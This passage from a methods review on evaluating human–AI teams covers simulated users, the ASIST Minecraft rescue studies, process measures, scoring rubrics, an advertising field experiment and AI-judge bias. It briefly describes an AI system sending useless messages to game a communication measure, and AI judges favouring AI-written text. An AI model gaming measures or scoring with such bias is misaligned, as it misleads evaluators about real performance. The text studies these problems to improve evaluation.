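| Real users' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Preferred to the autonomous agent's work | 86% | 66% | 74% |

Simulations with artificial users underestimated how often teams would finish. Shao and colleagues explain that real people made sure the work got done. Real sessions also averaged about 42 actions, while simulations allowed only 30 steps, so the extra time may account for part of the difference. The simulations also failed to predict where initiative would be shared most unevenly, which was in data analysis with simulated users but in related work with real people. Many of the real users had strong views about how to organise the papers and had to give the agent step-by-step instructions, which may also be why they were least satisfied with this task.

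The preference figures need some caution. Real people were judging work they had helped produce, while the autonomous agent had only the original request. Some of the teams' advantage may come from pride in their own work, and some from information the autonomous agent never received but could have used. The advantage for related work could also be small, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 79%.

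The simulated users were better at revealing what kinds of mistakes agents make. Shao and colleagues read 150 sessions with simulated users and 150 with real ones, and sorted the agents' failures into 26 types. Mostly the same types were common in both (rank correlation 0.80). Communication failures, such as not telling the user about progress, were the most common category in both, affecting 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. But agents misjudged the limits of their tools and resources in 28% of real sessions and only 13% of simulated ones, possibly because the real sessions used live tools and the simulated ones used stored databases.

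In another experiment, Shao and colleagues hired 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts to compare the usual design, without turns, with one in which the same agent and its human partner had to take turns. In each group, 70% preferred the design without turns. Fourteen out of 20 in one group could easily be chance, but 28 out of 40 across both would be unusual if people had no real preference. A testbed that makes partners take turns to keep its log tidy may therefore make an agent seem a less pleasant partner than it would be at work.

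Contributors have since added more tasks to Collaborative Gym, including some that involve operating a computer. The models in the published results date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform, but researchers can repeat the comparison between simulated and real users with newer agents.

### VirtLab's simulated rescue teams

Simulating a whole team is harder than simulating one user, because the members also have to respond convincingly to each other. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VirtLab, software for simulating teams. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and VirtLab creates a map and a team of language-model agents with personalities, roles and memories. The agents move, act and talk to each other, and the researcher can interview them afterwards.

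To check the results against real people, Almutairi and colleagues used data from *Minecraft* rescue missions. They simulated 20 teams, each with a medic, an engineer and a transporter who had to find 35 victims and take them to a hospital. After each mission, the agents answered a modified version of the human players' questionnaire, which covered communication, coordination, trust, leadership, confidence in the team and team processes.

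Real players gave their teams higher ratings on all six qualities. The gap was smallest for trust and largest for coordination and leadership. But the researchers had partly determined the simulated teams' trust themselves, by setting half of the teams to begin with high trust and half with low trust. They also compared only questionnaire answers, which can't show whether simulated teams would rescue as many victims as real ones or make the same mistakes.

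Almutairi and colleagues switched off parts of VirtLab and ran five agents on an easy map, three times for each version. The complete system rescued all 35 victims in an average of 731 steps. Without communication, the agents also rescued everyone, in an average of 718 steps. Communication therefore brought no measurable benefit on this task, although the researchers note that the search was fairly simple. Agents without memory took 1,062 steps, probably because they searched the same rooms again. A researcher who used this set-up to compare ways of communicating would be unlikely to find a difference, even if the same methods mattered a great deal to people on a harder mission.

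Simulation can also be slow, and five-agent runs on complex maps took an average of 12 hours. Of the twelve people who tried VirtLab, the three with the most simulation experience trusted it least, giving it 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9 from the five novices. Several participants noticed that some agents' interview answers didn't match their actions.

Almutairi and colleagues suggest that the simulated teams fell short partly because they had no shared history. Human teams remember what went wrong before and who is good at what, while these agents started each mission without such memories. The researchers present VirtLab as a way to explore ideas before an experiment with people, not as a replacement for one.

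### Three tiers of evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues give simulated people a similar role, in the middle of three tiers:

| Tier | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI system alone | Fast, cheap checks of basic ability |
| 2 | The AI system with stand-ins for people | Trying out ways of collaborating |
| 3 | The AI system with real people | Assessing systems close to deployment, or setting a baseline in a new field |

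Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated people show too little fatigue, emotion, bias and diversity. This could distort a team's score. A tired person may check an AI system's first 20 answers carefully and accept the next 20 without reading them, while a simulated person checks all 40 with equal care. The simulation would then overstate how many errors the team catches. Someone who has seen the AI system's wrong estimate may also keep their own estimate too close to it, and a simulated person may lack this bias or have it to a different degree.

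A pilot study with simulated people who vary too little can also lead researchers to recruit too few real teams. Suppose they want to detect a 10-point difference between two AI partners. If the scores of simulated teams have a standard deviation of 5, the earlier formula gives about four teams with each partner. If the standard deviation for real teams is 15, the researchers need about 36 with each.

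The second tier works only if simulated people pick out the same promising AI systems as real people would. A simulation that scores every team 10 points too low is still useful for screening, but one that gets the average right and reverses the ranking isn't. Neither Collaborative Gym nor VirtLab tested this, because the real users of Collaborative Gym worked with only one type of agent and VirtLab didn't compare AI partners. A direct test would run perhaps six AI systems on the same task with both simulated and real people. If the system that works best with real people came last in simulation, researchers who relied on screening would have discarded it before any real person had worked with it.

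## Recording how the team worked: the Minecraft rescue experiments

The real teams that VirtLab tried to imitate took part in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. ASIST researchers wanted to build AI advisers that could watch a team, work out what its members knew and intended, and help them work together better. They built a testbed that recorded almost everything the players did, and published the data.

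### Rescue missions

In the programme's Study 3, three people at separate computers searched a partly collapsed building in *Minecraft*. Each team played two 17-minute missions, which began with two minutes of planning, and its members talked over an audio link. They had different powers and knowledge:

| Role | Special power | Special knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Stabilises victims | What type of injury each victim has |
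| Engineer | Clears rubble and frees trapped teammates | Which rooms are likely to collapse |
| Transporter | Carries victims fastest | Whether a room contains victims, without going in |

The team earned 10 points for a victim with minor or moderate injuries and 50 for a critical one. These values affect which victims teams try to rescue first. The medic could stabilise a non-critical victim alone, but waking a critical victim required the medic and one other player. Each type of injury had its own safe zones, so a transporter who didn't know the type had to learn it from the medic. Players could also leave markers, such as "critical victim here", which appeared on a shared map.

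*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* describes two ways the researchers could disrupt a mission: a further collapse, which left new rubble for the engineer to clear, and a loss of signal, which took away the players' maps.

The study collected data from 113 teams. Most had one of six AI advisers, each built by a different group, while others had a human adviser or none. The advisers could only send text messages, not carry victims or clear rubble, and a team could complete its mission without them, so they were barely teammates in the sense used so far. Most of the measurements describe how the three people worked together.

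### Bomb disposal

Teams in Study 4 had to find and defuse bombs under rules described in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025). After three minutes of reconnaissance, a team had ten minutes in the field. The clock stopped whenever its members voted to return to a shop, where they could plan and buy tools for as long as they liked.

Each bomb requires one to three coloured tools in the right order, and the first tool starts a 15-second countdown. Each player can carry at most two of the three colours, so a player with red and blue tools who starts on a red-green-blue bomb needs a teammate with a green one within 15 seconds. Some bombs have to be defused in a set order, and some start fires if they explode.

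Online servers formed teams automatically from whoever was waiting, so many games could run at once without a researcher present. ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports 1,160 games and calls the dataset the largest public one on human–AI teams. But the 1,095 completed games came from only 276 people, one of whom played 131 times, so the dataset contains much less information about differences between people than the number of games suggests.

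The repeated games also make it hard to study learning. Teams playing their second to tenth game together scored on average 72 points less than teams playing their first, and 116 points less than teams that had played more than ten. A team on its first game could be three experienced players who had never met, and teams that stayed together past ten games were probably unusual to begin with.

### From an event to a piece of advice

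All the programs in the ASIST testbeds publish to one shared stream of messages, the message bus, and can read what the others publish. The adviser built by the University of Southern California shows how this works. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, describe an adviser that knew nothing about the building or the victims. It received only measures of teamwork. Suppose that the medic twice asks the engineer for help and the engineer doesn't come:

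1. The testbed publishes the players' actions to the stream, each with a time and a place.
2. Small programs called analytic components read the stream, calculate measures and publish the results. Here the measure is the number of requests that the engineer has left unmet.
3. The adviser reads this number and updates its estimate of how well the team is coordinating.
4. It compares the messages it could send and chooses the one it expects to improve teamwork most.
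5. The message appears on the players' screens, and the testbed records it, so that researchers can compare what happened before and after.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If the adviser estimates a 50% chance that the team is coordinating well, then observes two unmet requests, which are three times as likely in a badly coordinated team, its estimate falls to 25%. The designers set the strength of such links by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

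Other components estimated who was emerging as leader, how much the players trusted each other, how hard the team was working and whether members were using the skills of their roles. Researchers can add a new component without changing the game, and can run it on old recordings. The National Academies committee had asked for this kind of modularity.

### How well the advisers understood a team

An adviser that misreads a team will give it bad advice, so the programme had already tested, in Study 2, the ability to read a team. For *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) recorded 64 teams and planted a misunderstanding in each. Two players received a key in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third player's key reversed the meanings.

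The AI systems had to infer which key each player had and which parts of the building each player's map showed. They also had to predict whether a player would enter a room after seeing a teammate's marker, and what the team's final score would be. On average, they beat guessing by 0.35 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, while human observers beat it by 0.47. The humans' lead was larger on the tasks that involved false beliefs. However, each task had only two or three human observers, and they watched video and heard the players talk, while the AI systems worked mainly from the message stream. The gap may therefore come partly from this difference in information.

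### Whether the advisers helped

Pynadath and colleagues report that in Study 3, even teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with no adviser. But each condition had only 13 or 14 teams. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The standard deviation of mission scores was roughly 150 points, so an adviser would have had to add about 160 points, the value of more than three critical victims, for the study to detect the effect reliably. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* reports no clear benefit to performance in Study 4 either.

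Teams with the University of Southern California's adviser had the lowest mission scores of any group but the highest "collective effort", higher even than teams with a human adviser. The designers built the adviser to improve teamwork measures and gave it no model of the task. Its 13 teams had less gaming skill than the others and received the fewest messages, so the advice may not have caused either result.

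Pynadath and colleagues also examined what happened after particular messages. After the adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, the player did so less often in 12 of 18 missions. If increases and decreases were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least 12 decreases about one time in eight. The adviser also sent this message when players were ignoring an unusual number of requests, so the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. When the adviser instead suggested that someone help a player with at least five unmet requests, an improvement followed in only 2 of 20 missions.

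### Messages and mission scores

The six AI advisers sent 2,067 messages in Study 3. Williams, Bendell and colleagues sorted them into 14 types in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023). In a companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (2023), they compared three of these types with results in each team's second mission. The correlations below use each type's share of all the messages a team received.

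| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilised victims are waiting for transport | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes remain | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| A player's state of mind | Blue seems to need help | 14.5% | −0.08 |
| Motivation | Keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |

For several reasons, these correlations don't show that advisers should share more facts and cheer less, though that may be good advice.

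The advisers reacted to what the teams did, so correlations between their messages and team performance can be misleading. An adviser can report five stabilised victims only if the team has stabilised five, so a team that is doing well gives it more to report. The same study, *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023), found that among teams with one of the advisers, those that received a larger share of messages about using markers placed fewer markers (r = −0.60). The reminders might have discouraged players from placing markers, but the adviser might equally have sent them to teams that were already placing few.

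Which adviser a team had also matters, because some advisers sent a lot of encouragement and others sent none. Suppose adviser X rarely encourages its teams, and they average 600 points. Adviser Y constantly encourages its teams, and they average 500 because they happen to include weaker players. Pooling all the teams would produce a negative correlation between encouragement and score even if encouragement had no effect.

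Bendell and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each adviser's teams separately. Among teams advised by Charles River Analytics' system, score still rose with the share of information messages (r = 0.54) and fell with the share of motivational ones (r = −0.56). But each adviser worked with only about 14 teams, and the researchers tested many correlations without correcting for chance findings.

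Another difficulty is that shares add up to 100%, so a team that received a larger share of encouragement must have received a smaller share of something else. The positive and negative correlations are therefore partly the same finding. Messages about a player's state of mind had a correlation of −0.29 with score when measured by number, but only −0.08 when measured by share.

The information-sharing result also rests on only about 67 messages, 3.2% of the total, so most missions can't have had any. Motivational messages were more common but often poor. During one mission, an adviser told the team "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. A correlation that includes this mission is weak evidence about well-chosen encouragement.

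A small change to the testbed could settle the question. The software would withhold a random half of the messages the adviser was about to send. Because chance alone would decide which messages the team received, any reliable difference in what the team did next would be an effect of receiving the message.

### The main process measures

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, divide what evaluators need to measure into capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the team can do at the start, and performance is what it achieves. They argue that evaluators also need to examine interaction, because mission results alone won't reveal a team's weaknesses. For example, a rescue team could score well on an easy map even if its engineer ignored every request.

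| Process measure | How a rescue testbed can record it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Communication flow | Who speaks, how much and to whom | A team with a clear plan may need few words |
| Timing | Delay between finding a victim and completing the rescue | A team may delay on purpose |
| Coordination | Requests met, and time spent on one's own role | An ignored request may already be out of date |
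| Shared awareness | Whether markers match what is in the rooms | Players may have told each other aloud instead |
| Trust | Questionnaires and whether players comply with requests | People can trust a poor partner |

The delay in rescuing victims is an ambiguous measure, because a shorter delay is not always better. Bendell and colleagues point out that a team may stabilise its victims, gather them in one place and move them all towards the end of the mission. This strategy takes good coordination but would produce long delays.

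The theory of interactive team cognition provides another reason to record interaction. Nancy Cooke, who later led Arizona State University's part of ASIST, proposed it with her colleagues in 2013. It holds that a team's thinking is something its members do together, so researchers should measure it by observing the whole team as it works on its task, rather than by testing what each member knows and seeing how far the answers agree.

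The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same rescue. Suppose the transporter doesn't know which safe zone a victim needs, but the medic always says so just as the transporter arrives. A knowledge test would show that the transporter lacks information the medic has, while an observer would see the medic supply it exactly when it's needed. If the medic's microphone failed, the transporter wouldn't know where to take the victim, so the knowledge test still reveals a weakness that an observer could miss.

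Researchers can use the theory to decide what to examine, but not to judge which patterns are good. People's own impressions can't settle that either. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, compared teams with different mixtures of people and AI in a simulated emergency and found that perceived team cognition did not match measured performance.

### Questionnaires about people and teams

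Some differences between teams exist before the task starts. In *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, Asiala and McCarthy (2024) recommend measuring fairly stable traits, such as personality, emotional intelligence and whether a person prefers to work in groups. They also recommend measuring attitudes to a particular team, such as how united it feels and whether members believe it can succeed. Researchers can measure the traits beforehand, but they can measure attitudes to the team only after its members have worked together.

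To describe a team, researchers have to combine its members' scores, and the method affects how teams compare. Suppose three people score 2, 4 and 6 for conscientiousness, and the members of another team each score 4. The averages are equal, but the first team has more variation and a lower minimum. The average suits work in which members can make up for each other, but if one careless person can ruin the result, the minimum is more suitable. Asiala and McCarthy cite a meta-analysis in which a high average and low variation in conscientiousness were associated with better performance in professional teams but not in student teams.

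In Study 4, researchers measured potential for the task by players' sense of direction and gaming experience. They measured potential for teamwork by players' attitudes to groups, their social assertiveness and a test in which they judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Teams with more of either kind of potential rated their own teamwork higher, and rated their adviser higher in most respects. An adviser assigned to such teams by chance would therefore seem more trustworthy than it was.

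High-scoring teams rated their own teamwork more highly, so these ratings partly repeat what the score already measures. Teams' ratings of the adviser were not linked to the score. Players may have seen the adviser as an outsider that deserved neither credit nor blame.

### Predicting scores from conversation

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, tested how much a team's conversation reveals about its performance. Their method takes transcripts of 222 missions from Study 3, without any record of what players did in the game, and works in three steps:

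1. A program finds 12 topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and calculates how much of each transcript belongs to each topic.
2. Another program sorts the missions into eight clusters with similar mixtures of topics.
3. The researchers test how well a mission's cluster predicts its score.

Missions in the best cluster averaged 635 points and those in the worst 421. The clusters explained 18.5% of the variance in scores, and the researchers raised this to 25.4% by trying other ways of finding topics and clusters. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the share explained never exceeded 15.2% when they shuffled the scores 1,000 times.

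Explaining this much of the variance improves predictions for a single team only modestly. Predicting the average score for every team gives a typical error of about 150 points. Explaining 18.5% of the variance reduces that error by about a tenth, to roughly 135 points, and explaining 25.4% reduces it to about 130.

Even these figures may overstate the link between clusters and scores. The researchers used the same missions to form the clusters and to measure the link, and they chose the final set of clusters partly because it explained scores best. They didn't test it on new teams. Practice may also account for some of the link, since teams tended to score higher in their second mission and most clusters contained mainly first or mainly second missions. In the best cluster, 86% were second missions.

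*TRIBE* also reports how accurately the method predicts which cluster the full transcript will fall into: 47% after a tenth of the transcript, 76% after three-tenths and 90% after half. These figures don't show that the method can forecast a score with the same accuracy. The prediction also gets easier as the mission goes on, because the partial transcript makes up more of the full one.

In Study 4, the clusters explained 44.3% of the variance. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues suggest that unlimited planning time gave teams more opportunity to show how they worked. But the 231 games came from only 30 teams. If each team talks in a similar way and gets similar scores from game to game, the clusters may partly reflect which team was playing. In a third dataset, in which groups discussed a logic puzzle with one right answer, the clusters explained 14.8%.

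The researchers also used the clusters to check whether Study 3 had compared its advisers fairly. Of 28 missions without an adviser, 16 fell into the three best clusters, compared with 9 of 28 for teams with the University of Southern California's adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams had ended up without an adviser. This is possible, but they judged the teams by what team members said during the missions, when the adviser could already have influenced them. A test of skill before the first mission would be better evidence.

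### Whether process measures can stand in for team quality

If process measures reliably indicated a good team, researchers could evaluate teams on tasks whose results are hard to score or take months to appear. The ASIST evidence doesn't yet show that they do. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025), an earlier analysis of Study 3, found that teams scored higher when they put in more effort and spoke more words. But the measure of whether players used the skills of their roles was negatively related to score. The measures overlap, which can distort such a result, but a researcher who selected teams on skill use might have picked the wrong ones.

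Process measures are also easy to game. If a leaderboard rewarded evenly shared communication, a developer could make an AI system send a message every time its partner did, even if the message was useless. The adviser whose teams had the highest collective effort and the lowest scores may be a mild example, although nobody designed it to game the measure. One safeguard is to measure outcomes as well and check that they improve along with the process measures.

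The meaning of a measure also depends on the task. Frequent talk may help players exploring an unknown building but distract a player who has 15 seconds to defuse a bomb. So researchers need to validate a measure again when they change the task, ideally by checking whether it predicts the results of teams whose data they didn't use to develop it.

Some measures have no obvious equivalent for an AI member. *The ToMCAT Dataset* contains recordings of brain activity, heart rate and eye movements from 40 teams on a *Minecraft* rescue task. An AI system has none of these, and its answers to a trust questionnaire may not predict how it treats its partner. Wojton and colleagues recommend that evaluators who assess a person's attention and judgement also examine how the machine processes information and makes decisions. But there is no common scale for comparing a person's attention with a program's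 architecture.

Measures of behaviour are easier to apply to both humans and AI systems. Researchers can count how often any team member passes on something a teammate needs before being asked, or checks a doubtful claim before acting on it. They still have to interpret these measures differently when members' abilities differ. A two-second reply may show that a person was paying close attention, but for an AI system it may only reflect the speed of the hardware.

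The ASIST advisers also predate current language models. They relied on techniques such as hand-built probability models, and in Study 4 players could answer them only by choosing from preset replies, because the designers wanted to avoid errors in interpreting free text. A current model can follow the players' conversation, answer questions and explain its advice, so the weak results of these advisers are poor evidence of what a new one could achieve.

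Newer models also make some of the old measures less informative. Writing a clear, relevant message takes effort for a person in the middle of a rescue, so the number of such messages is some evidence of that person's commitment to the team. A language model can easily produce hundreds, so it is more useful to measure how teammates responded to its messages, for example whether they changed their route after a warning and whether the change was right.

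## Scoring the outcome of an open-ended task

Software could score the *Minecraft* rescue missions because the designers had given every victim a point value. Nobody can write an answer key for a conference plan, since two excellent plans may have different speakers, venues and budgets. Researchers therefore need a scoring procedure that specifies who or what judges the work, what they look for, how their judgements become a score, and which goal counts if the client changes the request midway.

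### Scoring guides

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists the criteria for good work and gives a scale for each. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some all human and others working with AI. Reviewers gave each proposal 1 to 5 points for novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, broad applicability, and soundness, as well as an overall score. Separate scores let researchers see when a proposal is original but unworkable.

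To test reliability, at least two graders score the same work independently. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose that two graders each pass 80% of plans and agree on 84% of them. If they had passed plans at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The graders therefore achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Averaging scores from more graders makes the result more reliable. If any two graders' scores correlate at 0.5, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

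Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if the guide gives so many points for detail that long plans always score highest. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), cited in *SoK* (2026), found that clarifying a guide made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. Graders who follow a guide strictly also can't give credit for a good idea that its criteria don't cover.

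The reviewers in Chen and colleagues' study gave the two kinds of team nearly the same overall scores, and both kinds improved when they revised their proposals a week later. But only one of the study's 20 research questions had proposals from both kinds of team. If one kind of team happened to get harder questions, that could have hidden a real difference.

### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can instead choose the better of two pieces of work on the same task, without knowing who made them. Their choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list in a scoring guide. To test reliability, researchers give the same pairs to several experts and show some pairs twice, with the order reversed.

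Comparing plans in pairs only ranks them against each other, so the top-ranked plan may still be bad. The number of pairs also grows quickly (twenty plans make 190), so researchers usually have experts judge a sample of the pairs and convert the results into ratings, as in the Elo system.

The comparison may not be blind either. Chen and colleagues trained a program to tell from a proposal's methods whether a team had worked with AI. It was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing. After experts have judged each piece of work, researchers can ask them to guess who made it, then check whether they favoured the work they believed people made.

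### Checks on parts of the work

Even an open-ended task usually has parts with right answers. Software can check, for example, whether a conference budget adds up or a program passes its tests. These automatic checks catch errors that a tired grader would miss, and they give the same result every time. Researchers can test them by checking a sample of the work by hand and counting missed errors and false alarms.

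A dull conference plan could pass every check, so passing them works best as a minimum requirement. A plan that costs twice the client's budget is useless, and points for good speakers shouldn't make up for that.

### The advertisement experiments

Real consequences, such as sales or patients' recovery, show whether the work achieved its purpose. But they also depend on many things outside the team's control, so researchers need large samples and, where possible, random assignment.

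*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, last revised October 2026) compares ratings of teams' work with its real consequences. In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned people recruited online in the United States to work with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, each with an image, a headline, a main text and a description. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. Participants received $9 and a chance of a $100 prize that depended on the number and quality of their advertisements.

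Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more suitable people. Personality could matter, for example, because *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) found that matching people with suitable AI personalities helps. But Ju and Aral excluded 83 human–human sessions, 14% of the total, because one partner dropped out. AI agents don't drop out, so the exclusion leaves out one of their practical advantages. The final sample of 1,258 people working with an agent and 976 working with another person produced 11,024 advertisements.

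**Output.** The winner depends on whether we count by person or by team:

| Average number of advertisements | Human–AI | Human–human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 5.8 | 3.9 | 50% more for human–AI |
| Per team | 5.8 | 7.6 | 24% fewer for human–AI |

An employer who pays by the hour would care more about output per person, while one with two people free and a deadline in 40 minutes would care more about output per team. The submission rules may also explain part of the difference, since both partners in a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, but a person working with an agent could submit alone. Nobody worked without a human or AI partner, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added to what one person could do.

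A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on scales from 1 to 7. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company as the agent, also rated them on the same scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the human–AI teams' advertisements scored.

| What they rated | Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| Image | −0.14 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of clicking | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.07 |

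Human–AI teams' advantage in text may not be entirely due to better writing. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and human–human teams left more of it blank, with completion rates for the headline, main text and description 15 to 17 percentage points lower. If raters took two points off for missing text, a gap of 16 percentage points would produce a difference of 0.32 points even if the writing were equally good.

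The human–AI teams' texts were also more alike. Raters who judge one advertisement at a time can't detect this, but it matters to a client who wants several different ideas.

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran a field test of about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X. They chose a similar range from both kinds of team, from the advertisements raters thought least likely to be clicked on to those they thought most likely. They divided these into 400 campaigns of five and showed each campaign in its own set of postcodes. The advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks.

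Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report after clicking. The click rates agree with the human raters' expectation that people would be equally likely to click on either kind of team's advertisements.

The ratings of text and images were less consistent with the field results:

- **Text:** Each extra point for text went with a click rate about 3.5% higher and a reading time about 5.5% longer. The link with reading time was no longer significant when the researchers analysed individual views instead of averages for each advertisement.
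- **Image:** Each extra point for the image went with clicks that cost about 18 cents less, compared with an average of $7.53, but this could be chance.
- **Likelihood of clicking:** Once the researchers had taken the text and image ratings into account, raters' statements about whether they would click did not help predict real clicks.

Ju and Aral argue that better text raised the human–AI teams' click rate by about 1%, and that the overall comparison hid this gain. This is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign text quality, so advertisements with better text may have differed in other ways. The test was also too small to settle the question. By its estimate, the human–AI teams' true click rate could be anywhere from about 6% lower to 4% higher. X's software also decided who saw each advertisement, so the results partly depend on how that software works.

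### AI judges

AI judges can apply a scoring guide to thousands of pieces of work quickly and cheaply, but researchers need to compare a judge with people who use the same guide before relying on it. In the advertisement experiment, the AI judge predicted that people would be more likely to click on the human–AI teams' work, but neither human ratings nor actual clicks showed this advantage.

An AI judge's scores can be close to people's on average and still be poor at separating good answers from bad ones. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers checked an AI judge's scores on 60 examples. The judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.75 points on a ten-point scale, but the correlation was only 0.34. This can happen when most answers get similar scores. If people's scores all lie between 5 and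 7, a judge that gives every answer a 6 is never more than one point off, but its scores don't show which answers are better. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4.1. Its scores were closer to people's than those of the other models they tested, but it often disagreed with people about which proposal was better.

GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals from teams that had worked with AI, although human reviewers saw almost no difference. The gap was largest for broad applicability. If GPT-4.1 had been the only judge, the researchers might have concluded that AI improved the proposals.

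**A taste for AI writing.** Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this preference more directly. They asked five language models to choose between two items, one described by a person and one by a model, and gave people similar choices. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the AI version:

| Type of text | People who preferred the AI version | Models that preferred the AI version |
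|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts of research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

Comparing the models' choices with people's matters because the models may prefer AI-written text for its quality. Only 13 research assistants provided the human choices, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) likewise points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better.

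The models seem to favour AI writing in general, with little added preference for their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has an interest in the question, but the data are public and others can check the analysis. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

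Other studies have found narrower preferences. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes research in which models that screen job applicants favoured résumés they had written over those by people or other models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own work but still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin's summary. Żatuchin also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers but nine favoured other models' answers.

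Researchers should show each pair in both orders, because many AI judges favour a particular position. Even then, this bias can make a strong preference look weak. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks whatever comes first 80% of the time and otherwise picks the AI version 90% of the time. Across both orders, it chooses the AI version in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of cases. Researchers should therefore also report how often the judge changed its choice when the order changed.

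Removing the authors' names also makes scoring less biased. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements, which contain no writing style to recognise. They gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Without labels, they no longer favoured their own. Ordinary text is harder to make anonymous, since *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that leading models can tell whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

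Researchers can also have software rewrite all the work in the same style before judging. In one experiment that Żatuchin cites, this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. But rewriting could remove differences in quality, and it's unsuitable if style is part of the task. Using a judge from a different model family avoids favouritism within a family, but it doesn't remove preferences that all the models share.

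The most useful safeguard against a biased AI judge is to have people score a random sample of the work from each kind of team. Suppose the judge gives human–AI teams an average of 75 and human–human teams 70. In the samples, it scores human–AI work 6 points higher than people do and human–human work 2 points higher. The corrected averages are 69 and 68, so four points of the five-point lead came from the judge's errors. If the researchers had pooled the two samples and subtracted the average error of 4 points from every score, the lead would still be five points.

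### How weights decide the winner

Suppose that Team E produces a plan worth 80 points in 60 minutes, and Team F produces one worth 70 points in 40 minutes. One way to combine quality and time is to subtract a penalty for each minute:

score = quality − w × minutes

| Penalty per minute (w) | Team E | Team F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 80 − 15 = 65 | 70 − 10 = 60 | Team E |
| 1 point | 80 − 60 = 20 | 70 − 40 = 30 | Team F |

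The teams tie when the penalty is half a point per minute. The right penalty depends on what the client would give up to have the plan sooner, so it can't be determined from the teams' work. A newsroom might choose a high penalty and a publisher of reference books a low one.

Dividing quality by time still sets a weight between the two. Team F would win with 1.75 points per minute to Team E's 1.33. A team that handed in a nearly worthless 10-point plan after two minutes would beat both with 5 points per minute.

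Researchers should report quality and time separately so that readers can apply their own weights. If they also want an overall score, they should fix and publish the weights before seeing any results. Otherwise they could choose, even unintentionally, weights that favour the team they hoped would win. It also helps to report the weight at which the winner changes. For example, "Team E wins if a minute is worth less than half a point" is more informative than a single overall score.

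### Outcomes beyond the product

Kulveit and colleagues want evaluations of human–AI teams to cover other things besides the quality of the work, such as the time and resources the team used, how stable its performance was and what the person learned.

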